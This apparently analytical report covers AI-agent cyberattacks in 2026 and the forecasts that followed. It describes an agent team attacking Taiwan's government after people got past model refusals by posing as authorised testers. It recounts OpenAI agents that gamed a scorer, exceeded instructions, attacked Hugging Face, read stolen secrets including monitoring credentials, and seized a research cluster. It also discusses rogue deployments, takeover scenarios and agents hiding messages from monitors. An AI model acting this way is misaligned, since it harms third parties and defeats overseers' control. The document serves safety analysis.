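Dream recovered 1,395 files that the system generated, or about 116 per wave. The team probably used them as a shared store, much as GTG-1002, the group that used Claude Code in 2025, used structured files.

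Access was the clearest thing that passed from one stage to another. After the agents cracked the 85 accounts, the system tried them on other internal systems that accepted the same login, and 84 worked. A team should gain most from sharing this kind of result.

The system also ran sessions labelled "Learning Cycles" in its logs, in which it searched public databases of flaws, code-sharing sites and security publications for techniques that suited the target's software. It then used the results in the next wave. SecureWorld reports that the system discarded seven false findings, including a supposed flaw that turned out to be an email server responding too slowly. People had to catch errors like these in GTG-1002's campaign.

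To decide what to try next, the system scored each finding by the strength of the evidence for it, and then scored whole plans. If a plan has n steps, the agents have confirmed c of them, and b is the estimated chance of an obstacle they can't get past, the score is roughly

score = (c / n) × (1 − b)

SecureWorld describes multiplying by b, the chance of an obstacle, but that would give higher scores to plans more likely to meet one, so the system almost certainly used 1 − b. With a 20% chance of an obstacle, a four-step plan with three confirmed steps scores 0.6, and a two-step plan with both steps confirmed scores 0.8. Plans that the agents have nearly finished testing therefore score higher.

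This makes the system's best-known prediction less impressive. The system gave the plan to reuse the cracked accounts a 99% chance of success, and 84 of the accounts, or 98.8%, worked. If the 99% came from this formula and the plan had fewer than 100 steps, the agents must already have confirmed all of them. The accounts also relied on the same trust between systems, so the 84 successes are closer to a single correct prediction than to 84 separate ones.

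These records are better evidence that context passed between waves than that it passed between the eight subagents within a wave. A subagent with its own target or technique needs less from the others, and an orchestrator can collect the results afterwards. There is also no comparison with eight isolated agents, so it is unknown how much of the damage depended on sharing context.

### Whether the campaign was fully autonomous

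SecureWorld called the attack fully autonomous in its headline, and Paganini (2026) uses similar language in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. Dream called it "near-autonomous". It wrote that the system could "adapt mid-operation without human intervention", but that building one this good takes careful adjustment to the task and to how the agents coordinate.

People did that work, and they also got around the models' initial refusals by presenting the operation as authorised security testing. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that people appear to have chosen the first targets and objectives. By her account, someone directed the team of agents to attack Taiwan, even if the agents chose many of the later steps themselves.

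Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described more human involvement than Dream did. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the ministry saw a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents such as OpenClaw, and The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* also describes some manual hacking. The ministry's investigators probably worked mainly from the victims' systems, where a command typed by a person can look the same as one from an agent. Dream had the attackers' own files, which are better evidence of how much people were involved.

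But even those files can't rule out human direction. They can record an agent choosing its next step, but they might not include instructions that someone gave through another program. Twelve waves in four days is an average of one every eight hours, which would have left time for someone to read the results and approve the next wave. The files also include internal status reports, which the attackers may have used to follow the work. The evidence supports the claim that the agents worked for long stretches without a person, but it doesn't show that nobody intervened during the four days.

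### Who blamed whom, and what Dream had to gain

Dream did not name the victim. Focus Taiwan reports that a source told the Financial Times the victim was Taiwan. The ministry then confirmed a July campaign against government agencies and said it showed clear signs of coming from overseas. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the ministry's cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on 20 July, 16 days after the last wave that Dream documented.

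Neither Dream nor the ministry named a group or a country as the attacker. News reports linked the campaign to China mostly because of its language. The internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the analysis of the targets was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* calls this strong evidence about the language the attackers spoke. It is much weaker evidence that they worked for a government. If agents wrote the reports, the script may also partly reflect the model's tendencies.

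Dream has a commercial interest in the story because it sells AI for cyber-defence, and news of a first autonomous attack on a government is very good advertising for it. Its *Research & news* page presents its work as helping nations to understand and neutralise threats. The National's *Dream says its platform has been ranked 'most powerful cyber-defence AI' globally* (2026) reports that the company raised $260 million in June at a valuation of $3 billion.

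That is a reason to discount the word "first" and the strongest claims about autonomy, but a weaker reason to doubt the attack itself, since the ministry confirmed both the attack and the use of AI agents. Dream has also been more careful elsewhere. *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) promotes Dream's research product Hero, but claims only "some evidence of AI-assisted tooling" in the attack it describes. One sign was that the attackers had installed Claude Code.

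### A theft operation in under six hours

An earlier case shows how quickly an attacker can now assemble a team of agents. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an intrusion from the second quarter of the year. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built an agent framework there. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, instructions for the agents and playbooks, which are files that set out how to carry out each kind of task. The framework stole thousands of credentials and fixed its own technical problems without an operator.

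The attacker both built and ran the framework in the six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* also counts the first break-in, while CyberInsider counts only building and launching the theft operation. Either way, the attacker spent far less time on preparation than the GTG-1002 operators, for whom building the framework was the hardest part.

Google's evidence has a different basis from Dream's. CyberInsider writes that the findings draw on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and on Google's tracking of attackers and activity on its own platforms. Like Dream, Google sells security services, but investigators working for a victim can examine the compromised systems directly.

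The case provides less evidence about sharing, because the work of stealing credentials from many places is easy to divide among agents. The playbooks did give the agents common context, but the attacker had prepared it beforehand. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* quotes Google's description of an "agent-enabled" campaign, which is a fair summary of the evidence. Agents made a mass theft quick, and they could have done so without learning anything from each other.

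### When the manual attacks worked better

Autonomous agents don't always succeed. On 30 July, Unit 42 published an analysis of a campaign whose operator sent an AI agent one instruction through the messaging service Telegram. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent got stuck on its first kind of target and estimated that probably none of the 84 live installations was exploitable. Without being told to by a person, it then compared ten families of software by how widely people used them, searched GitHub for popular attack code from 2026 and picked a new product to attack.

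The operator also ran a second track by hand, which produced the confirmed break-ins, according to a note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The agent had more freedom to choose its targets than the agents in Taiwan seem to have had at the start, but it achieved less. The two campaigns differed in too many ways to establish why. Choosing a good target is only the first step in an attack, and the system in Taiwan may have achieved more because it kept checking its findings and building on those that held up.

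The campaign is evidence that an agent can choose victims without asking, but not that agents can cooperate, since the decisions Unit 42 described came from one agent.

### More cases from exposed servers

Several more operations came to light in the autumn, often because the attackers had left their servers open. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* described a lone operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described another, who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, with Taiwan's emergency services among the targets.

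Acronis calls the 12 agents an "attack mesh", but neither that name nor the number of countries is enough to show that one agent's finding changed what another did. In computing, a mesh is usually a network whose members connect directly to one another, which would be closer to the forecast than an orchestrator that hands out separate jobs. An operator can cover many countries without the agents sharing anything, by giving each agent its own list of targets.

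Two other reports add to the evidence that spies use agents, but the evidence in each concerns a single agent, not several working together. In *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that an operator directed a Hermes agent from a phone, mostly using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent helped to survey networks, collect data and remove traces. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* describes an intrusion that the security company Hunt.io discovered in progress from hundreds of files on an open server.

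Attackers' exposed servers are useful evidence because they can hold agents' logs and notes, which victims never see. But the sample is skewed, because attackers who leave their files open are probably more careless than most. A careful group with a better-coordinated team of agents might never appear in reports based on these servers.

Google, which has sources besides exposed servers, also saw more teams of agents. *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) gives advice on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar agent frameworks, which were meant for security testing. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent frameworks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups were adopting AI across their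 operations, and that the frameworks speed up multi-stage intrusions. These intrusions require some results to pass from one stage to the next, but a conventional program can pass them along, as the pipeline in Mexico did.

### The autumn surge

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but were not new types of attack, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

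Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes breaches of every kind. A single widely exploited flaw, or one compromised supplier with many customers, could also cause a sudden jump in reports.

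On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

These warnings are good evidence that attackers were using AI more, and the British one mentions agents. But they are weak evidence that agents shared context, because a thousand criminals who each run one agent would produce the same rise in breaches as a smaller number of criminals with well-coordinated teams.

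### How attackers get capable models

An attacker who uses a developer's service has to get past its safeguards and risks losing the account. Resold access makes it harder for the developer to know who is using the model, but the developer can still block requests or close the account. An attacker can run an open-weight model on private or rented machines, where no developer sees the requests. The attackers in Taiwan used freely available models, so they could have done this in July.

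The agent software is also hard to withdraw. ARTEX's author withdrew it on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use in late November. One copy contained a backdoor, so some attackers who downloaded it may have exposed their own machines. Developers would have the same problem withdrawing an open-weight model, because existing copies would keep working.

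However, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Agents first obtained Hugging Face's production credentials on 11 July 2026, which suggests that open-weight models could reach the ability seen in that attack between mid-January and mid-February 2027.

### Why that date is uncertain

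The simple calculation assumes that the best public models in July were as good as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But about 95% of those agents ran on OpenAI's internal research model, which outsiders could not use or test. A better calculation would be

T = r + L

where r is the date when a publicly available model first matched the internal research model at hacking, and L is the lag of six to seven months. If that happened in July, T is the same as before. If it took until October, T moves to April or May 2027. Nobody outside OpenAI can fix r precisely, because OpenAI has deactivated the internal model.

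The date could also be earlier. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, repeated one of the main break-ins. If a large group of Sol agents could have carried out the whole attack, open-weight models would only need to match Sol. That looks less likely because the internal model drove the main chain of the attack, but nobody has tested whether Sol agents could do it.

The computing cost of such an attack is also uncertain, because it depends on whether an attacker would need only the 700 or so agents that took part or all of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. To illustrate with invented figures, if each agent used 10 million tokens at $1 per million, 700 agents would cost $7,000 and 30,000 would cost $300,000. Many criminals could afford $7,000, but $300,000 would put off most of them.

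It's unclear which of these sums is closer to what an attacker would need. OpenAI's agents spent much of their effort on a scorer that didn't exist, and an attacker with a chosen target could skip that. But a single agent, 38148c, found both the first working credentials and the first leak, and nobody could have picked it in advance. An attacker with fewer agents might need to run them for longer, or might just be unlucky. A shared store would help, because agents running one after another could still build on earlier results.

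The lag may be longer for cooperation than for finding flaws. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to collaborate and persist, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that working well together depends on more than general ability. An open-weight model could therefore match the July agents at finding flaws but be worse at using what other agents found. An attacker can partly compensate by providing a shared store, a division of labour and instructions for using them, as the people behind the Taiwan campaign apparently did with the models available in July.

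## August to December 2026: Disputed forecasts of what comes next

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 predicts that attackers will do deliberately what OpenAI's own agents did by accident. It says hostile groups "will refine and distill offensive agent collectives" and aim them at chosen organisations. The report calls this a near-term threat and expects the attacks to be more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face, but gives no date. Its main reason is that defenders have planned for human attackers, who have limited attention and need time to coordinate. Agents can follow many leads in parallel, share what they find and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own.

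The same report calls what happened in July an "outlier scenario", but the forecast can still hold because an attacker can deliberately arrange conditions that came together at OpenAI by chance. Agents with a shared store and an instruction to attack don't need to be given an impossible task before they attack.

Attackers may gain little, however, from hundreds of agents organising themselves if they can get in through predictable passwords and forgotten test features, as the team that attacked Taiwan's government did. The July agents would also have been hard to steer, since they spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. An attacker who wants one company's data would probably prefer an orchestrator that keeps the agents on task. Attacks could therefore get worse, as OpenAI predicts, without attackers organising them the way it expects.

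### How near July came to something worse

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, worries more about what agents might do without an attacker. In a personal post on 28 August, she wrote that the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or read answer files. Dwarkesh Patel quotes the line in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. The figure is her sense of how close the attack came to a takeover, not of how likely a takeover is.

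Her dated forecast is narrower. She thought frontier agents would probably be capable of setting up a rogue deployment within six months, that is, by the end of February 2027. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running on a company's computers without anyone there knowing. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reproduces the passage containing her forecast.

In her scenario, the rogue agents then weaken the systems meant to detect them, recruit each new model the company trains, and gain control of its research as staff hand more of it to AI. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same AI systems, and the agents seize power. Cotra gives no probabilities for these five later steps. As an illustration, even if each had a 70% chance once the one before had happened, the chance of all five would be only about 17%.

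On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra described the July agents' lack of interest in people as one of the most comforting parts of the story. The agents rarely thought about human overseers, even to deceive them. One agent proposed malicious code for a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, but the agents don't seem to have planned even a step or two beyond that.

Cotra thinks this indifference was fragile. The agents took their research ideas from the ExploitGym paper, which describes an automated check. She thinks that if the paper had said people read the transcripts, the agents would probably have worked just as hard to fool people, for instance by reading staff messages to learn whether anyone had noticed them. She also thinks they would have launched more agents if they had found an easy way to. Nobody can check these guesses because OpenAI has deactivated the model.

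Other agents came closer to a rogue deployment on 19 July, after the period METR studied. They ran on a different internal model, from the same family as the later Astra models. They gained administrator access to a research cluster. According to OpenAI's timeline, which Patel quotes, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents also took control of the practice targets that other agents were connecting to.

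Patel finds this more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face and notes that no independent team has investigated it. He argues that the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment, or even agents copying their own parameters to outside machines, though he doubts that either happened. An OpenAI researcher known as Roon replied that the machines the agents took over were separate from the ones with access to model parameters. If that's right, the agents are much less likely to have copied their parameters. They were also conspicuous enough to set off the alert that led OpenAI to shut them down.

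Cotra was not sure there would be another warning this clear, because later groups could hide their activity better. Patel expected more warnings but suspected this would be the last one he could understand.

### Whether copies fail together

William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a model can be dangerous even if it doesn't carry a harmful aim from one task to the next, because a situation that brings out the aim in one copy will probably bring it out in many. He published this on 26 August, the same day as METR's report, so he wrote without its findings.

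He describes two ways this could happen. Agents can pass a bad idea to one another, as they did on the July message board. Or many agents can encounter the same trigger in a place they all use, such as a company's code repository, and go wrong without communicating.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy does something dangerous 1% of the time when tested alone. The test result would be the same whether the copies fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, about ten will misbehave at any one time, and almost never more than 30. If they fail together, none will misbehave 99% of the time, and all 1,000 will misbehave at once the other 1%.

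The events of July give this forecast some support, since over 90% of the agents already on the message board joined the attack. But Anderson concedes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually ready to join. At most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched took part. The copies seem to have reacted similarly to being stuck, and agents with solvable tasks mostly never got stuck.

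There is also some experimental evidence against rapid spread. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied how misaligned ideas pass between agents and found the risk easy to reduce at present. He suspects, though, that such experiments have trouble reproducing the ideas that would catch on in a real group.

The copies' similarity also helps defenders, because a monitor that catches one copy should catch most of the others. This works only if the monitor doesn't share their weakness, so Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family.

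### Whether groups acquire bigger goals

Anderson also expects groups of agents to pursue more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them. His argument loosely follows a post by Oak Hu and Alex Mallen, which the newsletter Against Moloch lists as *AI swarms are starting to pose indirect takeover risk*.

The argument is that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access than it has, so it has more reason to recruit others. Groups should then form around ambitious goals more often than around modest ones. Inside a group, an agent that acquires a bigger goal also has more reason to spread it. When a company shuts groups down, the survivors will tend to be persistent and well hidden, traits that Anderson expects to go with ambition.

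In May, before any of these cases were public, Mallen had made a related argument in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. The paper calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" because an agent that has one benefits from giving it to others, who will then work towards it. A model could pass its developer's tests with harmless aims and still pick up dangerous ones in use. Mallen's example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a while often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as the trait spread through public posts. He considered the danger quite unlikely with models at the time because they were unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning.

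Some 1,200 agents in the July group exchanged messages for five days, but their goal was still only to pass a test. Anderson calls this mixed evidence. The agents looked for others when they got stuck, as his argument predicts, but they were stuck because OpenAI had given them impossible tasks, not because their goals were too ambitious. He expects this to change as models improve and only the most ambitious goals remain out of reach for one agent. But better models can't solve impossible tasks either, so if developers keep setting them, groups could go on forming around trivial aims.

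The agents' goal did not grow during the attack, although their methods escalated. They wanted to know how a scorer worked and ended up controlling another company's servers. Their modest purpose made little difference to the victim. The message board returned after OpenAI had cleared it, but training and the impossible tasks are enough to explain that, and there is no sign that the agents who rebuilt it wanted more than the earlier ones did.

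One of Mallen's footnotes gives a reason to find the July events less reassuring than they look. An agent whose goal ends with its task can't wait for a better opportunity, so it may take bigger risks of getting caught. This fits the July agents, which were conspicuous. A group with a long-term goal would have reason to stay quiet, so the groups people discover will mostly be those with narrow goals.

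These warnings are less independent than they seem. Hu helped Patel write his essay, Mallen helped with the research for it, and Anderson builds on both. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the attack with Cotra, had commented on a draft of Mallen's May article. The warnings may all be right, but their agreement adds little evidence beyond the arguments themselves.

### A faulty test or ordinary bad security

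Other observers thought the events of July revealed more about OpenAI's test than about a new danger. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Fortune (2026) that the system had stuck to its goal and pursued it in "the cleverest way it could think of". On this view, the system found an unwelcome solution because OpenAI had set the goal badly.

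Cotra's own evidence partly supports this. When Patel suggested that a hacking test had put the agents in a hacking frame of mind, she pushed back and pointed to the OpenAI agents that also tried to get around their restrictions when given an impossible biology task. The fault in the task therefore seems to matter more than its subject. But the July agents pursued their goal by other means even though OpenAI had told them to use only the specified flaw, and many of them wrote that they were exceeding the task.

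Better test design will also be hard to guarantee. OpenAI writes that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that agents can solve every problem as intended. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time there and received a reward. If faulty tasks are a normal part of training, the main cause of what happened in July was less unusual than "outlier scenario" implies.

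The case for ordinary bad security is that both companies were so exposed. Willison (2026) quotes the commentator Martin Alderson, who wrote in July that Hugging Face has "an enormous attack surface" because its business involves running other people's models and code. Willison was also puzzled that OpenAI hadn't noticed. A company that runs less outside code might have kept the same agents out. The agents might also never have found each other without the shared password to the package cache.

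Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports the opposite view, that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The British tests support this view, since the agents there could leave each other messages without breaking out of anything. Better security can close a route, but closing it doesn't explain why agents in separate runs tried to cooperate.

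After the discovery of the German wiki, Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 472* that escapes by agents may be "the new normal". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that more capable agents will more often create their own ways to communicate, and worries that this will help them develop their own goals. However, the wiki discovered in September had been used by agents active from May to early July, before OpenAI's repairs. Its discovery shows that the problem was wider than people had thought, but not whether it continued after the repairs.

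Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, questions the evidence. OpenAI searched its agents' written reasoning for signs of plotting, but studies have found that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning unrelated to how they reached an answer. This objection does little to weaken the finding that the agents cooperated, because METR could follow files and instructions from one agent to the next and see what the receivers did. It is more serious for claims about motives. If the written reasoning is unreliable, it can't firmly establish either that the agents meant to sacrifice themselves for the group or that their goal was narrow.

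### Whether groups will stay easy to watch

Anderson warns that groups of agents may become harder to monitor as developers train models to work together. If training limits how many tokens or turns agents can use, it rewards brief messages, which people may find harder to interpret. Adding another model to catch bad behaviour could also backfire, because as long as the behaviour brings high scores, training pushes agents to do it more subtly or to help each other hide it from that model. In the worst case, they would learn to hide their messages in ordinary-looking text.

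OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat rely partly on monitoring agents' written reasoning, which would be less useful if agents learned to hide their aims there too. But agents working as a group have to communicate, and their messages give defenders something to read that a lone agent wouldn't produce. In July, the board held tens of thousands of messages in plain but clumsy English.

### What tests of single agents leave out

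Testing agents one at a time doesn't show what a model would do on finding that other agents had already begun an attack. Suppose each of N agents has a chance s of starting one by itself, and a share j of the agents join once they see it. The chance that an attack starts is

P(start) = 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

and roughly jN agents then take part. If s is 0.1% and N is 1,000, an attack starts 63% of the time. A developer that tested 100 agents separately would have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one start an attack. If j is 90%, about 900 agents take part, and if j is 1%, about ten do. The single-agent test gives the same result in both cases, because it never measures j.

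Even if a better model makes each agent less likely to overstep, a large enough group will probably still include one that does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model cuts each agent's chance of overstepping from 40% to 3%, and that agents act independently. With ten agents, the chance that at least one oversteps falls from 99% to 26%. With 100 agents, it falls only from almost 100% to 95%.

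Researchers have found other properties that don't carry over from one agent to many. According to Anderson, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that agents which each accept correction can resist it as a group, and Makins and colleagues show that monitoring each agent separately fails when an attacker splits a harmful task between them. Developers have done little to test for this. In August, Anderson found only two such tests in the system cards that developers publish with new models: some basic tests of group ability for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. In that simulation, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

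Some of a model's good behaviour may also depend on its suspicion that it is being tested. But suspicion doesn't always make agents behave well. The July agents knew they were taking a test, and their beliefs about its scoring led them to attack Hugging Face. In a group, one agent's guess about who is watching can also spread to all the others, as the belief in an imagined scorer did.

### Which observations would favour each forecast

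A developer could measure j directly by giving a few hundred agents a mix of solvable and impossible tasks, letting them discover a shared store, and planting a message from an agent already attacking a practice network. Comparing the agents with solvable tasks to the rest would show whether an attack spreads beyond agents that are stuck. Anderson leaves open whether ambitious goals spread more easily or their holders just try harder to spread them. The developer could answer this by planting a narrow goal in some runs and an ambitious one in others, with the same number of messages for each.

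Clark reports that when Google DeepMind had a swarm of agents solve mathematics problems, the agents started "cheating and counter-cheating". Cheating in groups evidently also occurs with models other than OpenAI's and on tasks other than hacking tests.

Future incidents could also help to separate the forecasts:

| Forecast | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will adopt collectives | Recovered logs in which agents organise an attack among themselves on a target a person chose | Attackers keep to single agents and simple teams after open-weight models match the July agents |
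| Agents can set up a rogue deployment by the end of February 2027 | Agents start others unnoticed, in a realistic test or by accident | Capable agents try this in realistic tests and monitors keep catching them |
| Copies fail together | Most agents with solvable tasks join an attack they find under way | Only agents that are already stuck or cheating join |
| Groups acquire bigger goals | A group chooses a target that has no bearing on its members' tasks | Planted ambitious goals spread no better than narrow ones |
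| July was a faulty test or bad security | Large deployments with working tasks and production safeguards stay free of such groups | A group forms and attacks under production safeguards |

A repeat under production safeguards would most weaken the view that July was an outlier, because OpenAI's main reassurance is that its products have protections the test lacked. A repeat in which the agents chose their own target would be less informative. The July agents already did that when they chose Hugging Face for a narrow purpose, so why agents choose a target matters more than whether they choose it themselves.

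Months without a known incident would be harder to interpret, because they could mean that the repairs worked or that groups had become better at hiding. OpenAI and Anderson give no dates for their forecasts, so a calm 2027 would not clearly refute either of them. Cotra does give a deadline, the end of February, but the forecast is about whether agents could set up a rogue deployment, so it could be right even if none of them tries.
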